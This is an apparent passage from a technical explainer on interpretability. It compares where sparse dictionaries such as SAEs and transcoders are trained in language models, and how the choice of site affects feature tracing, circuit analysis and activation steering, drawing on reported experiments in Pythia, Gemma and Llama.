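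Laptev and colleagues therefore checked the scores against activations. They took 250 samples from each of four datasets (web text, simple stories, mathematics and Python code) and picked five tokens per sample. For every active residual latent, they recorded which of its three best matches were also active. Latents whose only active match was in the MLP did tend to have a high s_M and a low s_R.

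After layer 18 of the model's 26, the share of latents with only an MLP match falls and the share with only a residual match rises, which suggests that the last layers create fewer new features. But the most common group, labelled "From nowhere", had no active match. The team suggests that sporadic activations or simple matching errors may explain this. A latent can also fall into different groups on different tokens, so it may not have a single origin.

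### How far to trust decoder matching

*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, a later study by Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), compared the cosine method with interventions. They looked for triples in which a latent from the previous residual layer and an MLP-output latent together predict a target latent in the residual stream after the layer. They then removed the MLP latent's contribution from the MLP output and measured how much the target changed. They counted a change of at least two of the target's standard deviations as a strong effect.

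In layer 8 of Pythia-160M, 38,125 of 262,735 triples (14.5%) had a strong effect. Among triples where the cosine between the MLP latent and the target was at least 0.7, 70.2% did. A close match with an MLP latent is thus fairly good evidence that the MLP writes the feature.

The lack of a close match is poor evidence that it doesn't. In 88.0% of the strong triples, neither the MLP latent nor the earlier residual latent had a cosine of 0.7 or more with the target, and in 62.1% neither reached 0.4. Cosine matching did better in Gemma 3 4B, where the corresponding figures were 53.6% and 18.9%. However, the researchers tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked of about 231,000 Gemma triples, so the two models' figures aren't directly comparable.

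The miss rate may also look worse than it is, because two standard deviations can be a small change for a sparse latent. If a latent has an activation of 10 on one token in 1,000 and 0 on all others, its standard deviation over all tokens is about 0.32, so a drop from 10 to 9.3 would count as strong. The team seems to have calculated the deviation this way, since a related test gave a median effect of 40.6 standard deviations, which is possible only for latents that rarely fire. Many of the missed triples could therefore be minor contributions, which might not matter to someone looking for a latent's main source. Knowing what fraction of the target's activation each removal took away would help.

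In a related test, Droste and colleagues removed residual latents before the layer and measured the MLP-output latents that usually fire with them. Of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs, 91.9% showed a strong effect. Even a feature that an MLP creates depends on what was already in the residual stream, so a search of MLP outputs alone can identify the layer that wrote a feature but not the earlier features it was made from.

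### Testing for known concepts

A researcher can start from a list of known concepts and test how many each dictionary has learned, instead of browsing latents. Sparse probing does this by training a classifier on a few latents to detect a labelled property, such as the sentiment of a text or its language.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose used sparse probing to compare SAEs on MLP outputs with skip transcoders for the same MLPs. The two scored about equally, with skip transcoders slightly ahead in later layers. The researchers were surprised that the transcoders did so well. Since transcoders read the MLP's input, the probed properties seem to be about as easy to find on either side of the MLP. This is only indirect evidence about the residual stream, because a transcoder's training doesn't favour latents for information that the MLP doesn't use.

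A direct comparison would use residual and MLP-output SAEs from the same layers, with equal width and L0, and measure how well the best few latents at each site detect each concept. It should also include a linear classifier trained on the raw activations at each site. If the classifier detects a concept but the latents do not, the concept is present at that site but the dictionary has not captured it. If neither detects it, the concept is probably absent, or at least not stored in a linear form.

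The two sites should differ most on concepts that only one of them contains. When attention copies a person's name from earlier in the text, the name enters the stream at the new position without passing through an MLP. A residual dictionary could have a latent for the name there, but an MLP-output dictionary could have one only if a later MLP also wrote the name. When an MLP erases a feature completely, only the MLP-output dictionary can capture the erasure. As with delta loss, the fairest test would compare the residual dictionary at a given layer with all the MLP-output dictionaries up to that layer, using the same total number of latents for both.

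## Which site suits circuit analysis?

Dictionaries built on MLPs are best suited to circuit analysis for finding which layers produce a behaviour. Residual dictionaries are more convenient when you only need to know which concepts the model uses at a few depths. Transcoders seem better than SAEs on MLP outputs for tracing what MLPs do, although plain transcoders have sometimes raised the model's loss more. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, circuits of ordinary MLP neurons can be about as small as circuits of SAE latents, so circuit analysis may not need a dictionary.

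A circuit is a small part of a model that accounts for one behaviour, such as choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject. Its nodes can be latents or neurons, and its edges represent the effect of one node on another.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it, usually by setting each outside node to its average value over a dataset. Let m be a score for the behaviour, for example how much higher the model scores the right verb than the wrong one. Then

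faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m(M) is the full model's score, m(C) is the score with only the circuit intact, and m(∅) is the score with every node ablated. Completeness uses the same formula, but ablates the circuit and leaves the rest intact. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. If the full model scores 4, the fully ablated model 0, the circuit 3 and the rest of the model 0.4, faithfulness is 0.75 and completeness is 0.1.

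A circuit can be nearly sufficient for a prediction without being necessary for it. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories and scored its circuits by the probability of the correct next word. After "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons alone gave "mirror" 96% of its normal probability. With those neurons removed, the word still had about 90% of its normal probability. The model evidently has other ways to predict "mirror" that the three-neuron circuit leaves out.

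Average faithfulness can also mislead, because when the model scores the right verb only slightly above the wrong one, the denominator is close to zero and faithfulness on a single prompt can fall far outside the range from 0 to 1. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a report on a project at AI Safety Camp, describes this problem in Gemma 2 2B. A circuit of about 1,000 nodes had a mean faithfulness of 0.83 over 50,538 prompts, but only 0.53 over the 16,433 prompts on which the model scored the right verb clearly higher. The circuit worked well on about half of those 16,433 prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

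The score's denominator also depends on the site. Ablating every residual node removes all information about the prompt, while ablating every MLP node leaves the embedding and attention working. The same score at two sites can therefore represent different amounts of computation, as with loss recovered.

### Pass-through nodes

A residual node in a circuit doesn't show which component wrote the signal, as in the earlier "French" example. An MLP-output node identifies the layer but doesn't show how the MLP computed the signal, because the dictionary's encoder receives only the MLP's output.

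Residual circuits also contain many nodes that only pass a signal along unchanged. If layer 3 writes a signal that layer 20 uses, a circuit with MLP nodes can connect the two layers with a single edge. A circuit with a residual dictionary at every layer needs a latent for the signal after each layer from 3 to 19, for a total of 17 nodes.

A residual stream dictionary covers every path from earlier to later layers, while a circuit of MLP nodes also needs nodes for attention and the embedding.

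### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, avoided choosing a site by using dictionaries for the residual stream, the MLP outputs and attention in every layer. They trained their own for Pythia-70M and used Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 2B. Each node is a latent or an error term at one site and one token position. Because the error term ε is included, the latents and the error term add up to the original activation exactly:

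x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c + ε.

The method compares pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The direct way to measure a node's effect is to run the model on the first prompt, set that node to its value from the second, and record the change in m. This takes a separate run for every node, so the team estimates the effects from gradients instead. For latent j,

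estimated effect = (g · dⱼ) × (fⱼ on the second prompt − fⱼ on the first),

where g is the gradient of m with respect to x. For the error term, the estimate is g · (ε on the second prompt − ε on the first). Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all nodes at once. They turned out too low in the first MLP and the early residual layers, so the team used integrated gradients, which average the gradient over ten points between the two values. Nodes with an average effect above a threshold form the circuit.

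With the single-gradient version, the estimates at one site add up to g · (x on the second prompt − x on the first). The error term's estimate is therefore exactly the part of the site's estimated effect that the latents don't account for. In the paper's first version, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) noted that error terms generally accounted for a smaller share of the effect when the dictionary was better, and suggested using this share to judge a dictionary.

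Effect estimates from different sites can't simply be added, because an MLP output is one term of the residual stream that follows it. The same gradient g therefore applies to both. Suppose that switching to the plural prompt raises the "plural" signal in the stream by 8, of which the current MLP supplies 2, and that g · d is 0.5, where d is the signal's direction. The residual latent then has an effect of 4, which already includes the MLP-output latent's effect of 1. Marks and colleagues allow for this overlap when they calculate the weight of an edge between neighbouring residual layers, by leaving out any effect that passes through the attention or MLP nodes between those layers.

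The team tested the method on subject–verb agreement in four kinds of sentence, including ones that begin like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". About 100 nodes explained most of Pythia-70M's performance, and about 500 explained most of Gemma's. With individual coordinates of the activations instead of latents, the team needed about 1,500 nodes in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to explain half of the performance. The team left the first third of the circuit out of these tests because early nodes respond to specific words and the test sentences used different words.

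For sentences with a relative clause, the researchers also examined smaller circuits by hand, with 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. In both models, latents that detect whether the subject is singular or plural come from the MLP outputs and the residual stream. Gemma also has latents that track whether a noun phrase is singular or plural and stay active until the phrase ends. At least two groups of these latents come only from residual dictionaries in layers 11 to 18. One possible explanation is that attention copies this information to each new position, in which case a circuit built only from MLP outputs would miss it.

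Both of these hand-examined circuits have a faithfulness of only 0.21, but a partial circuit can still be useful. In one test, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M to distinguish professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They found a circuit of 67 latents and removed the 55 they judged irrelevant to the profession. On balanced biographies, accuracy on profession rose from 62% to 89%, while accuracy on gender fell from 87% to 54%, close to chance.

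### Error terms as circuit nodes

Removing the error terms at one kind of site shows how much a circuit depends on them. Marks and colleagues found that removing the residual stream error terms severely disrupted the model and lowered the highest faithfulness a circuit could reach. Removing the error terms for MLP outputs and attention did less damage. The AI Safety Camp project found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B.

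One would expect this from the delta losses at the two sites. Even small errors can do severe damage because they can build up over the layers. In the Pythia dictionaries, the error terms made up 1% to 15% of the variance.

The result counts against the residual stream, because an error term has no description. If a residual circuit works only with its error terms in place, some of the explanation is missing. Node counts don't show this, because an error term is a whole vector but counts as one node.

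The content of the residual error terms is still unclear. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* proposes that they hold intermediate steps towards later latents, which the dictionaries miss because of cross-layer superposition. A commenter suggested instead that removing the error disrupts later layers by giving them an input unlike any they normally receive. One of the project's researchers replied that inserting the error terms from the other prompt shifts the model towards the other verb, which suggests that the terms carry prompt-specific information. The commenter agreed that this weakens the disruption explanation but thought that both explanations could be partly true.

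The same commenter pointed to earlier work by Engels and colleagues, who could predict about half of the SAE error linearly from the input activation. That half may consist of features the dictionary has not learned, and the rest may be noise the dictionary introduces. Restoring the two halves separately would show which of them the circuit depends on.

### Circuits with only residual dictionaries

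*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes circuits that use only residual dictionaries, placed at intervals through the model rather than at every layer. The method learns a mask that keeps or removes each latent, instead of applying a threshold to estimated effects. One circuit reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 latents.

Spacing the dictionaries widely removes most of the pass-through nodes. If they are ten layers apart, a signal that lasts for ten layers needs one or two nodes instead of ten or eleven. This is probably partly why the circuit is so much smaller than those of Marks and colleagues, though the search method also differs.

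The drawback is that the layers between two dictionaries remain unexplained. The circuit can show that "plural subject" at one depth leads to "plural verb" at another, but not which attention heads or MLPs make the connection. Optimising the mask for the task itself is also risky, because the search may find latents that produce the right answer but aren't the ones the model mainly relies on. A low completeness score would be some evidence against this.

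### Circuits of MLP neurons

Arora and colleagues asked whether circuits need dictionaries. They used the same four agreement tasks with Llama 3.1 8B and compared the 32K Llama Scope dictionaries with the model's raw activations. For each type of node, they ranked the nodes on 300 pairs of prompts, added them to the circuit starting with the highest-ranked, and tested the circuit on 40 new pairs. They ranked the nodes first with integrated gradients and then with RelP.

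| Nodes | Ranked with integrated gradients | Ranked with RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Raw MLP outputs | Circuits about 100 times larger than with MLP activations | Higher faithfulness than before |
| Raw MLP activations | Circuits somewhat larger than with SAE latents | Near-perfect faithfulness and completeness with about 200 neurons |
| Latents of MLP-output SAEs | Smaller circuits than with MLP activations | Slightly better than before |
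| Latents of residual SAEs | Smaller circuits than with MLP activations | No improvement |

The factor of 100 between MLP activations and MLP outputs is the clearest result. Both describe the same layer, but only the activations have a privileged basis. Suppose a single neuron carries the signal for "plural". The MLP's final projection turns that signal into a vector with non-zero entries in nearly all of the stream's 4,096 coordinates. If those entries contribute equally to the verb, a circuit needs 2,048 output coordinates to capture half of that neuron's effect.

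In the earlier comparison between latents and neurons, Marks and colleagues used "neuron" to mean any single coordinate of an activation, including coordinates of the residual stream and of MLP outputs. Their figures of 1,500 and 50,000 therefore show that raw coordinates at these sites are a poor basis for circuits, but don't show that the same is true of real MLP neurons.

RelP closes the remaining gap between neurons and SAE latents. It calculates gradients while treating the attention pattern, the divisor in each RMSNorm and part of the MLP's nonlinear function as constants. Llama's MLP still multiplies two quantities together, which would count every effect twice. If the quantities are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but multiplying each one by its gradient and adding the results gives 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12. RelP therefore halves the gradient at this step. RelP needs one backward pass, compared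 with ten for integrated gradients in this study. The final tests all use the unmodified model.

Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 MLPs, or about 459,000 per token, so a circuit of 200 neurons is very small. It covers only part of the computation, because attention and the embedding keep working normally in these tests. The comparison favours SAEs in one respect, because Arora and colleagues let SAE circuits include error terms, which neuron circuits don't have. Each error term adds 4,096 numbers to the circuit but counts as a single node.

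Arora and colleagues focus on neurons and do not rank the two kinds of dictionary, so their study doesn't settle whether SAEs trained on the residual stream or on MLP outputs give smaller circuits. RelP slightly improved results for MLP-output latents but not for residual latents, so any ranking could depend on the attribution method.

In Gemma 2 2B, circuits of MLP activations were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of raw MLP outputs, and close in size to SAE circuits. The same pattern held in Gemma 2 9B. Using 65K dictionaries instead of 16K ones made little difference to circuit size in the 2B model, so the narrowness of the SAEs probably didn't put them at a disadvantage.

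The most important raw coordinates are also distributed differently across layers at each site. In Llama, the highest-scoring MLP activations are spread fairly evenly over the layers. The highest-scoring MLP output coordinates are heavily concentrated in the last two layers, and the highest-scoring residual stream coordinates tend to be in later layers. A circuit made from the top few hundred MLP output coordinates would therefore cover mostly the final step, in which the model promotes a verb form, and little of how the model identified the subject. These results are for raw coordinates ranked with integrated gradients, so dictionaries might show a different pattern.

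Neurons can be harder to understand than latents, even when there are few of them. One important neuron, in layer 19, responds negatively to plural subjects in English. Its positive activations follow a less clear pattern and seem to include plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. In a second experiment, on the chat version of the model, Arora and colleagues traced how it answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 high-scoring neurons and selected by hand 23 that had meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer as expected for every group except the one for the general concept of a state.

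Edges are a bigger obstacle to reading such circuits. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons in the agreement tasks, the team needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness above 80%. That is too many to check by hand, and the researchers say that how to group neurons is still an open problem.

### What transcoders add

Because a transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input, its latents describe what the MLP responds to as well as what it writes.

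This makes it possible to connect latents in different layers with a simple formula. Let latent k, in an early layer, have activation fₖ and decoder direction dₖ. Let latent j, in a later layer, have encoder direction eⱼ. At the same token position, latent k directly contributes

fₖ × (eⱼ · dₖ) ÷ s

to the input of latent j, where s is the divisor of the RMSNorm before the later MLP. (The norm's gain can be folded into eⱼ.) With an activation of 4, a dot product of 0.5 and a divisor of 2, the contribution is 1.

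If an attention head carries the signal from one position to another, the contribution becomes

fₖ × A × (eⱼ · Wdₖ) ÷ s,

where A is the attention weight between the two positions and W is the matrix by which the head transforms what it copies. Once A and s are fixed at their values on a given prompt, everything between the two latents is linear. (In Gemma, the divisor of the RMSNorm after attention has to be fixed too.) The dot products depend only on the weights of the model and the transcoders, so they show which latents could influence each other on any prompt.

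An MLP-output SAE has no such formula, because the MLP's nonlinearity lies between earlier latents and the SAE's latents. The gradient through the MLP changes from token to token, so an edge calculated on one prompt may not hold on another. Transcoders avoid this problem by replacing the MLP with a simpler approximation. With either kind of dictionary, holding attention fixed leaves unexplained why a head attended where it did.

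### Reconstruction and interpretability of transcoders

The evidence on how well transcoders stand in for MLPs conflicts. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, found that splicing transcoders into GPT-2 small raised the loss less than splicing in MLP-output SAEs of the same sparsity. The Gemma Scope team later found the reverse in Gemma 2 2B and suggested four possible reasons:

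- Transcoders may scale less well than SAEs to larger models or newer architectures. Gemma has gated MLPs, for example, and GPT-2 does not.
- JumpReLU may help SAEs more than it helps transcoders.
- One of the two implementations may contain an error, either in Gemma Scope's transcoders or in the earlier study's SAEs.
- Other improvements in training may have helped SAEs more. The GPT-2 study used a low learning rate and none of the newer methods for preventing dead latents.

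Paulo and colleagues compared the two in their 2025 paper, along with skip transcoders, which add a direct linear path from the MLP's input to its output:

m̂ = D·TopK(Eu + b) + Su + c.

Here u is the MLP's input and S is the matrix of the linear path. All the dictionaries in the table use TopK. Fuzzing and detection are the automated interpretability tests described earlier, and the last column is the percentage by which splicing raises the loss.

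| Model, latents, K | Type | Fuzzing | Detection | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 32K, 32 | SAE | 74.6% | 70.2% | 1.10% |
| | Transcoder | 85.4% | 78.7% | 1.23% |
| | Skip transcoder | 86.4% | 80.9% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M, 32K, 64 | SAE | 71.8% | 67.2% | 0.79% |
| | Transcoder | 83.7% | 77.5% | 1.46% |
| | Skip transcoder | 86.9% | 81.1% | 0.59% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 131K, 32 | SAE | 77.2% | 71.7% | 1.50% |
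| | Skip transcoder | 85.7% | 79.4% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 131K, 32 | SAE | 80.5% | 75.8% | 1.60% |
| | Skip transcoder | 84.6% | 79.6% | 0.53% |

In Pythia-160M, plain transcoders raised the loss more than SAEs did, as in Gemma Scope. Pythia-160M is about as small as GPT-2 small and has no gated MLPs, and none of these dictionaries use JumpReLU, so the reversal can happen without a larger model, a newer architecture or JumpReLU. Improvements in SAE training since the GPT-2 study and a weak SAE baseline in that study remain good candidate explanations. The other factors could still contribute in Gemma, because the Pythia comparison covers only one small model.

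Skip transcoders raised the loss less than SAEs did in every row, and in Gemma 2 2B the increase was only a third as large. Part of each MLP's behaviour is apparently close to linear, and the skip connection can handle that part without using any of the K active latents. This is consistent with McDougall and colleagues' finding that a skip connection lowered FVU in Gemma 3.

For circuit analysis, the advantage of a skip transcoder's linear path is that it keeps the connections between latents linear, since a signal d that enters the MLP leaves it as Sd. But an effect that travels along this path passes through no latent, so it has no description. A skip transcoder could have an excellent loss because S produces much of its output, and it would then explain less of the MLP than its loss suggests. Paulo and colleagues expect skip transcoders to be better for circuits but did not test this.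 A good first step would be to measure how much of a circuit's total effect passes through S.

Transcoders and skip transcoders have a clearer advantage in interpretability. They scored higher than SAEs in every comparison, by 4 to 15 percentage points on fuzzing, which is more than the gap between residual and MLP-output latents in Llama 3.1 8B. Explanations of their latents also stayed more accurate when the latents were only weakly active. For circuit analysis, switching from an MLP-output SAE to a transcoder will probably make the nodes easier to interpret than switching to a residual-stream SAE would.

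Paulo and colleagues point out that adding the identity matrix to a skip transcoder's skip matrix S makes it predict the residual stream after the MLP, as a residual dictionary does, instead of the MLP's contribution alone. This is exact only if the transcoder reads the stream before normalisation. Even then, its latents describe what the MLP does, and everything that earlier layers wrote passes through the skip connection without being decomposed into latents.

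### A test with known neurons

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows the true features, so a good reconstruction doesn't prove that a dictionary has found them. Korznikov and colleagues built their small five-layer model to avoid this problem. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active contribute on any token. Every MLP output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors, the kind of sum a sparse dictionary is supposed to recover.

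The neurons are also easy to interpret. In a detection test, they scored 0.87, compared with 0.61 for those in an ordinary model with the same loss. One neuron responds to loud noises, and another to the moral at the end of a story.

The team trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, both with 8,192 latents and eight active at a time. The normalised squared error was 0.010 for the transcoder and 0.038 for the SAE. They then compared each neuron's true output vector with the most similar decoder direction in each dictionary. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE.

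Even random directions would produce some similarity in this test. In the model's 256 dimensions, the closest of 8,192 random directions to a given vector typically has a cosine of about 0.24 with it. After subtracting that baseline, the transcoder's relative lead is larger, at roughly 0.47 against 0.23.

The SAE did poorly even though its decoder could in principle contain all the true vectors. Korznikov and colleagues argue that an SAE can reach a low reconstruction error with directions that have little to do with the computation, whereas a transcoder must also reproduce how the output depends on the input.

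Interference may be a simpler explanation. An SAE has to infer which eight neurons were active from the sum of their outputs, with only one linear reading per latent. If the neurons' vectors pointed in random directions and the eight active ones had strength 1, the strongest false reading among the thousands of silent neurons would typically be around 0.67. An active neuron weaker than that could easily lose its place among the top eight. The transcoder avoids this problem because it can read the MLP's input as the neurons do.

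The main objection to the test is that the transcoder has nearly the same design as the MLP it imitates. The researchers anticipated this and repeated the comparison with four and 16 active latents and with two other sparsity rules. The transcoder had the lower error every time, although only by about a third with one of these rules. But all of these variants still apply a linear map to the input and keep a few of the strongest responses, as the model's own MLP does. MLPs in ordinary language models don't work this way, so the transcoder's advantage there could be smaller.

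Researchers could check this with another MLP from the same project. Korznikov and colleagues also trained an ordinary MLP of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one, and each of its neurons mixes about 150 of the original neurons. Unlike the sparse MLP, this imitation is not built like a transcoder, but researchers could still train an SAE and a transcoder on it and compare their directions with the original vectors. They could also test the residual stream by training a dictionary on it after the same layer, since the MLP writes the same known vectors into that stream.

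## Which site suits steering?

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs to change what it writes. Adding a fixed vector has the same effect whether researchers add it to the residual stream or to the MLP output. But the site matters for clamping, which sets a latent to a chosen value. Clamping a residual latent controls how much of a concept the stream holds in total, while clamping an MLP-output latent controls only how much one layer adds. Researchers usually steer with residual latents, more by convention than because a direct test has favoured them.

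### Adding a vector

Let d be a latent's decoder direction and α the strength of the push. Adding αd to the MLP output of layer i gives

r(i−1) + a(i) + (m(i) + αd) = r(i) + αd,

which is the same as adding αd to the residual stream after that layer. Later layers read only the sum, so the two edits have identical effects. In Gemma, this requires adding the vector after the second RMSNorm, which would otherwise rescale it.

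A researcher can therefore take a direction from an MLP-output dictionary and add it to the residual stream, or the reverse. The choice of dictionary still matters because the two contain different directions and may lead to different steering strengths. Researchers often set α to a multiple of the latent's highest activation. If a residual latent for "this text is in French" reaches 8 and its MLP-output counterpart reaches 2, a factor of 3 adds 24 units in the first case and 6 in the second, so a fair comparison has to use vectors of the same length.

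The equivalence also fails if the intervention drops the error term. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes raising one latent, decoding the full list of latents and passing the result to the next layer. Reconstruction error then affects the model along with the steering, and replacing activations with reconstructions usually does more damage at the residual stream than at MLP outputs.

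### Clamping a latent

To clamp latent j to a value c, researchers encode the activation x, replace fⱼ with c, decode, and add the error term back. Everything except latent j cancels out, which leaves

x + (c − fⱼ)dⱼ.

The effect on the stream is therefore

residual clamp: r(i) + (c − f)d

MLP-output clamp: r(i) + (c − f′)d′,

where f and d belong to the residual latent, and f′ and d′ to the MLP-output latent. Even if the two directions are identical, the activations differ. In the earlier example, the stream inherits 6 units of "French" and the MLP adds 2, so f is 8 and f′ is 2.

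| Clamp value | Change at the residual site | "French" left in the stream | Change at the MLP site | "French" left in the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | 0 | −2 | 6 |
| 10 | +2 | 10 | +8 | 16 |

Clamping the MLP-output latent could also bring the total to zero, but only at a value of −6, which a researcher can impose even though the encoder never produces negative values. On a token where the stream inherits 3 units, the value would have to be −3, so no fixed setting of the MLP-output latent reproduces a residual clamp on every token.

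The difference grows when researchers clamp at several layers. Suppose only MLPs write along d after the first clamp and nothing erases the signal. Clamping residual latents to 10 at four successive layers keeps the stream's component along d at 10. Clamping MLP-output latents to 10 at the same layers adds 10 each time, so the component reaches 46, including the 6 already present.

An MLP-output clamp is better for testing the effect of one layer's contribution. Clamping to zero there removes the 2 units that this MLP added and leaves the rest of the signal alone. A residual clamp is the more natural choice for keeping a concept out of the text altogether, since it doesn't require finding every layer that added the concept.

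### What later layers can restore

After an MLP-output clamp to zero, later layers can still read the other 6 units, as with splicing. Even after a residual clamp, later layers may be able to rebuild the signal from other information in the stream, such as the identity of the French words, or they may write more of it, as they would have without the clamp.

Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes behaviour that fits this account. The company trained an SAE on the residual stream at layer 19 of Llama 3 8B Instruct and built a chat interface that let users change its latents while keeping the error term. Strengthening a behaviour normally took one latent, but preventing a behaviour often meant setting several latents to negative values. Goodfire suggests self-repair as an explanation, in which later layers may amplify a single strengthened latent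 but restore a single suppressed one.

Steering some latents had little or no effect, even though similar-looking ones worked well. Goodfire conjectures that the cause is cross-layer superposition, in which layers after the edit write the rest of the feature. If so, clamping at the MLP output should work even less well, because it affects only the part written by one layer, while clamping in the residual stream affects everything written along that direction so far. Goodfire gives no measurements for either explanation.

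Laptev and colleagues come closest to comparing the effects of removing latents at different sites. They used their matching method to find likely sources of residual latents after layers 6, 12 and 18 of Gemma 2 2B, looking in the previous residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output. They then removed the active sources from one token's activations and checked whether the target latent switched off. The test covered about 13,000 active latents from 35 web texts.

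In most cases, the target switched off only when the researchers removed all of its active sources. Removing one source had less effect when others were active. Residual sources had the most influence, as one would expect if the stream typically inherits more of a signal than a single MLP adds. When a target had both a residual and an MLP source, removing the residual source sometimes switched off the MLP source as well, because the MLP reads the stream that the researchers had edited.

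This experiment removes the inherited 6 units before the layer runs, whereas a residual clamp after the layer removes all 8. It also measures a latent's activation and the model's loss, not whether the generated text changes as intended. It therefore supports the account of how signals survive an edit but doesn't show which site steers better.

### Side effects of a larger edit

Directions in superposition overlap, so an edit along one also changes others. Suppose another feature's direction has a cosine of 0.2 with d. The residual clamp to zero removes 8 units along d and lowers that feature's reading by 1.6, while the MLP-output clamp removes 2 units and lowers it by 0.4. The residual clamp therefore disturbs unrelated features four times as much. The ranking can reverse when the aim is to raise a concept. In the clamp to 10, for example, the MLP-output edit is larger.

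Large additions also weaken the existing signal through RMSNorm. If the added vector is perpendicular to the stream and equally long, the combined vector is √2 times as long, so the next layer's normalisation shrinks everything that was already there by 29%. This shrinkage depends only on the size and direction of the added vector, not on which dictionary supplied it.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

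SAEs did poorly in the largest comparison of steering methods, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). *AxBench* steered the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models in the residual stream, at layers 10 and 20 of the 2B model and layers 20 and 31 of the 9B model. For each layer, it took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of SAE latents. The steered model had to follow ordinary instructions while bringing in one of these concepts.

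GPT-4o-mini rated every response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0. The researchers used five instructions per concept to choose the strength of the edit and another five to test it. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | What it does | Score |
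|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds a written instruction to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Trains small additions to the model's weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction to detect and steer the concept | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Adds the average difference between activations with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| SAE | Adds the latent's decoder direction | 0.165 |
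| SAE, latent chosen with labelled texts | Adds the direction of the latent that best detects the concept | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Adds the direction of a classifier for the concept | 0.098 |

These results are evidence against steering with SAE directions, but not against steering in the residual stream. Difference in means and ReFT-r1 also add a vector there, and both steer better than SAE directions.

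Good detection did not lead to good steering. Using labelled texts to choose latents raised their average detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but their steering score fell slightly. The linear probe, which was among the best detectors at 0.940, was among the worst at steering.

Wu and colleagues also tried clamping with the error term kept, which scored 0.088 on average, compared with 0.165 for addition. The gap is surprising because most of the instructions are unrelated to the concept, so the latent should usually be inactive, and clamping an inactive latent to c is the same as adding c units.

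The published formula subtracts the encoder's raw reading for the latent without first applying the threshold that sets weak readings to zero, which may help explain the result. If the code did the same, clamping would have moved the stream along d even where the latent was off, by an amount unrelated to the chosen strength. That would also fit the team's report that very small clamp values had much the same effect as large ones. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against clamping in general.

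### Choosing latents by their effect

The main reply to *AxBench* is that it tested badly chosen latents. It chose them by their Neuronpedia descriptions, which are based on the texts that activate a latent, not on the latent's effects. *AxBench* acknowledges that these descriptions often focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

Arad and colleagues propose choosing latents by an output score. Like Liu and Deng, they use the unembedding matrix to find the tokens that a latent promotes, and they keep the top 20. They then strengthen the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at the highest-ranked of those tokens in the model's next-token prediction. With p as that token's probability and V as the size of the vocabulary,

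P = (1 − rank ÷ V) × p

output score = P with the latent strengthened − P without.

A separate input score measures how often the tokens that activate the latent are among the same 20. The team calculated both scores for 100 residual latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the model, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few latents scored highly on both.

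One layer 8 latent responds to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Strengthening it had no useful effect, and eventually the model began repeating "school", as if it had just read "primary". A layer 22 latent for hair has an output score of 0.81, and at a suitable strength the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

In the team's own test, raising the minimum output score to 0.9 roughly doubled the number of promoted tokens in the generated text. That test is somewhat circular because it counts the same tokens that define the output score, so the results on *AxBench* concepts are more informative.

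| Layer of Gemma 2 9B | SAE score from Wu and colleagues | Arad and colleagues, all latents | Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as twofold to threefold, but part of it appears before any filtering. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain this part. Filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31 compared with their own unfiltered results.

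Filtering also removes a concept from the average when its latent fails the threshold, while the published scores for LoRA and the other methods cover all 500 concepts. The filtered SAE score is close to LoRA's 0.602 at layer 20, but LoRA might have scored higher on the selected concepts. Prompting still scores much higher, at about 1.07 in both layers.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected latents differently. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums and matched residual latents to the tags users had given them, such as "baseball". A latent matched a tag well if the share of a post's tokens on which it fired predicted whether the post had that tag. After removing rare tags and latents with very low output scores, they kept the best pairs, up to 50 per forum.

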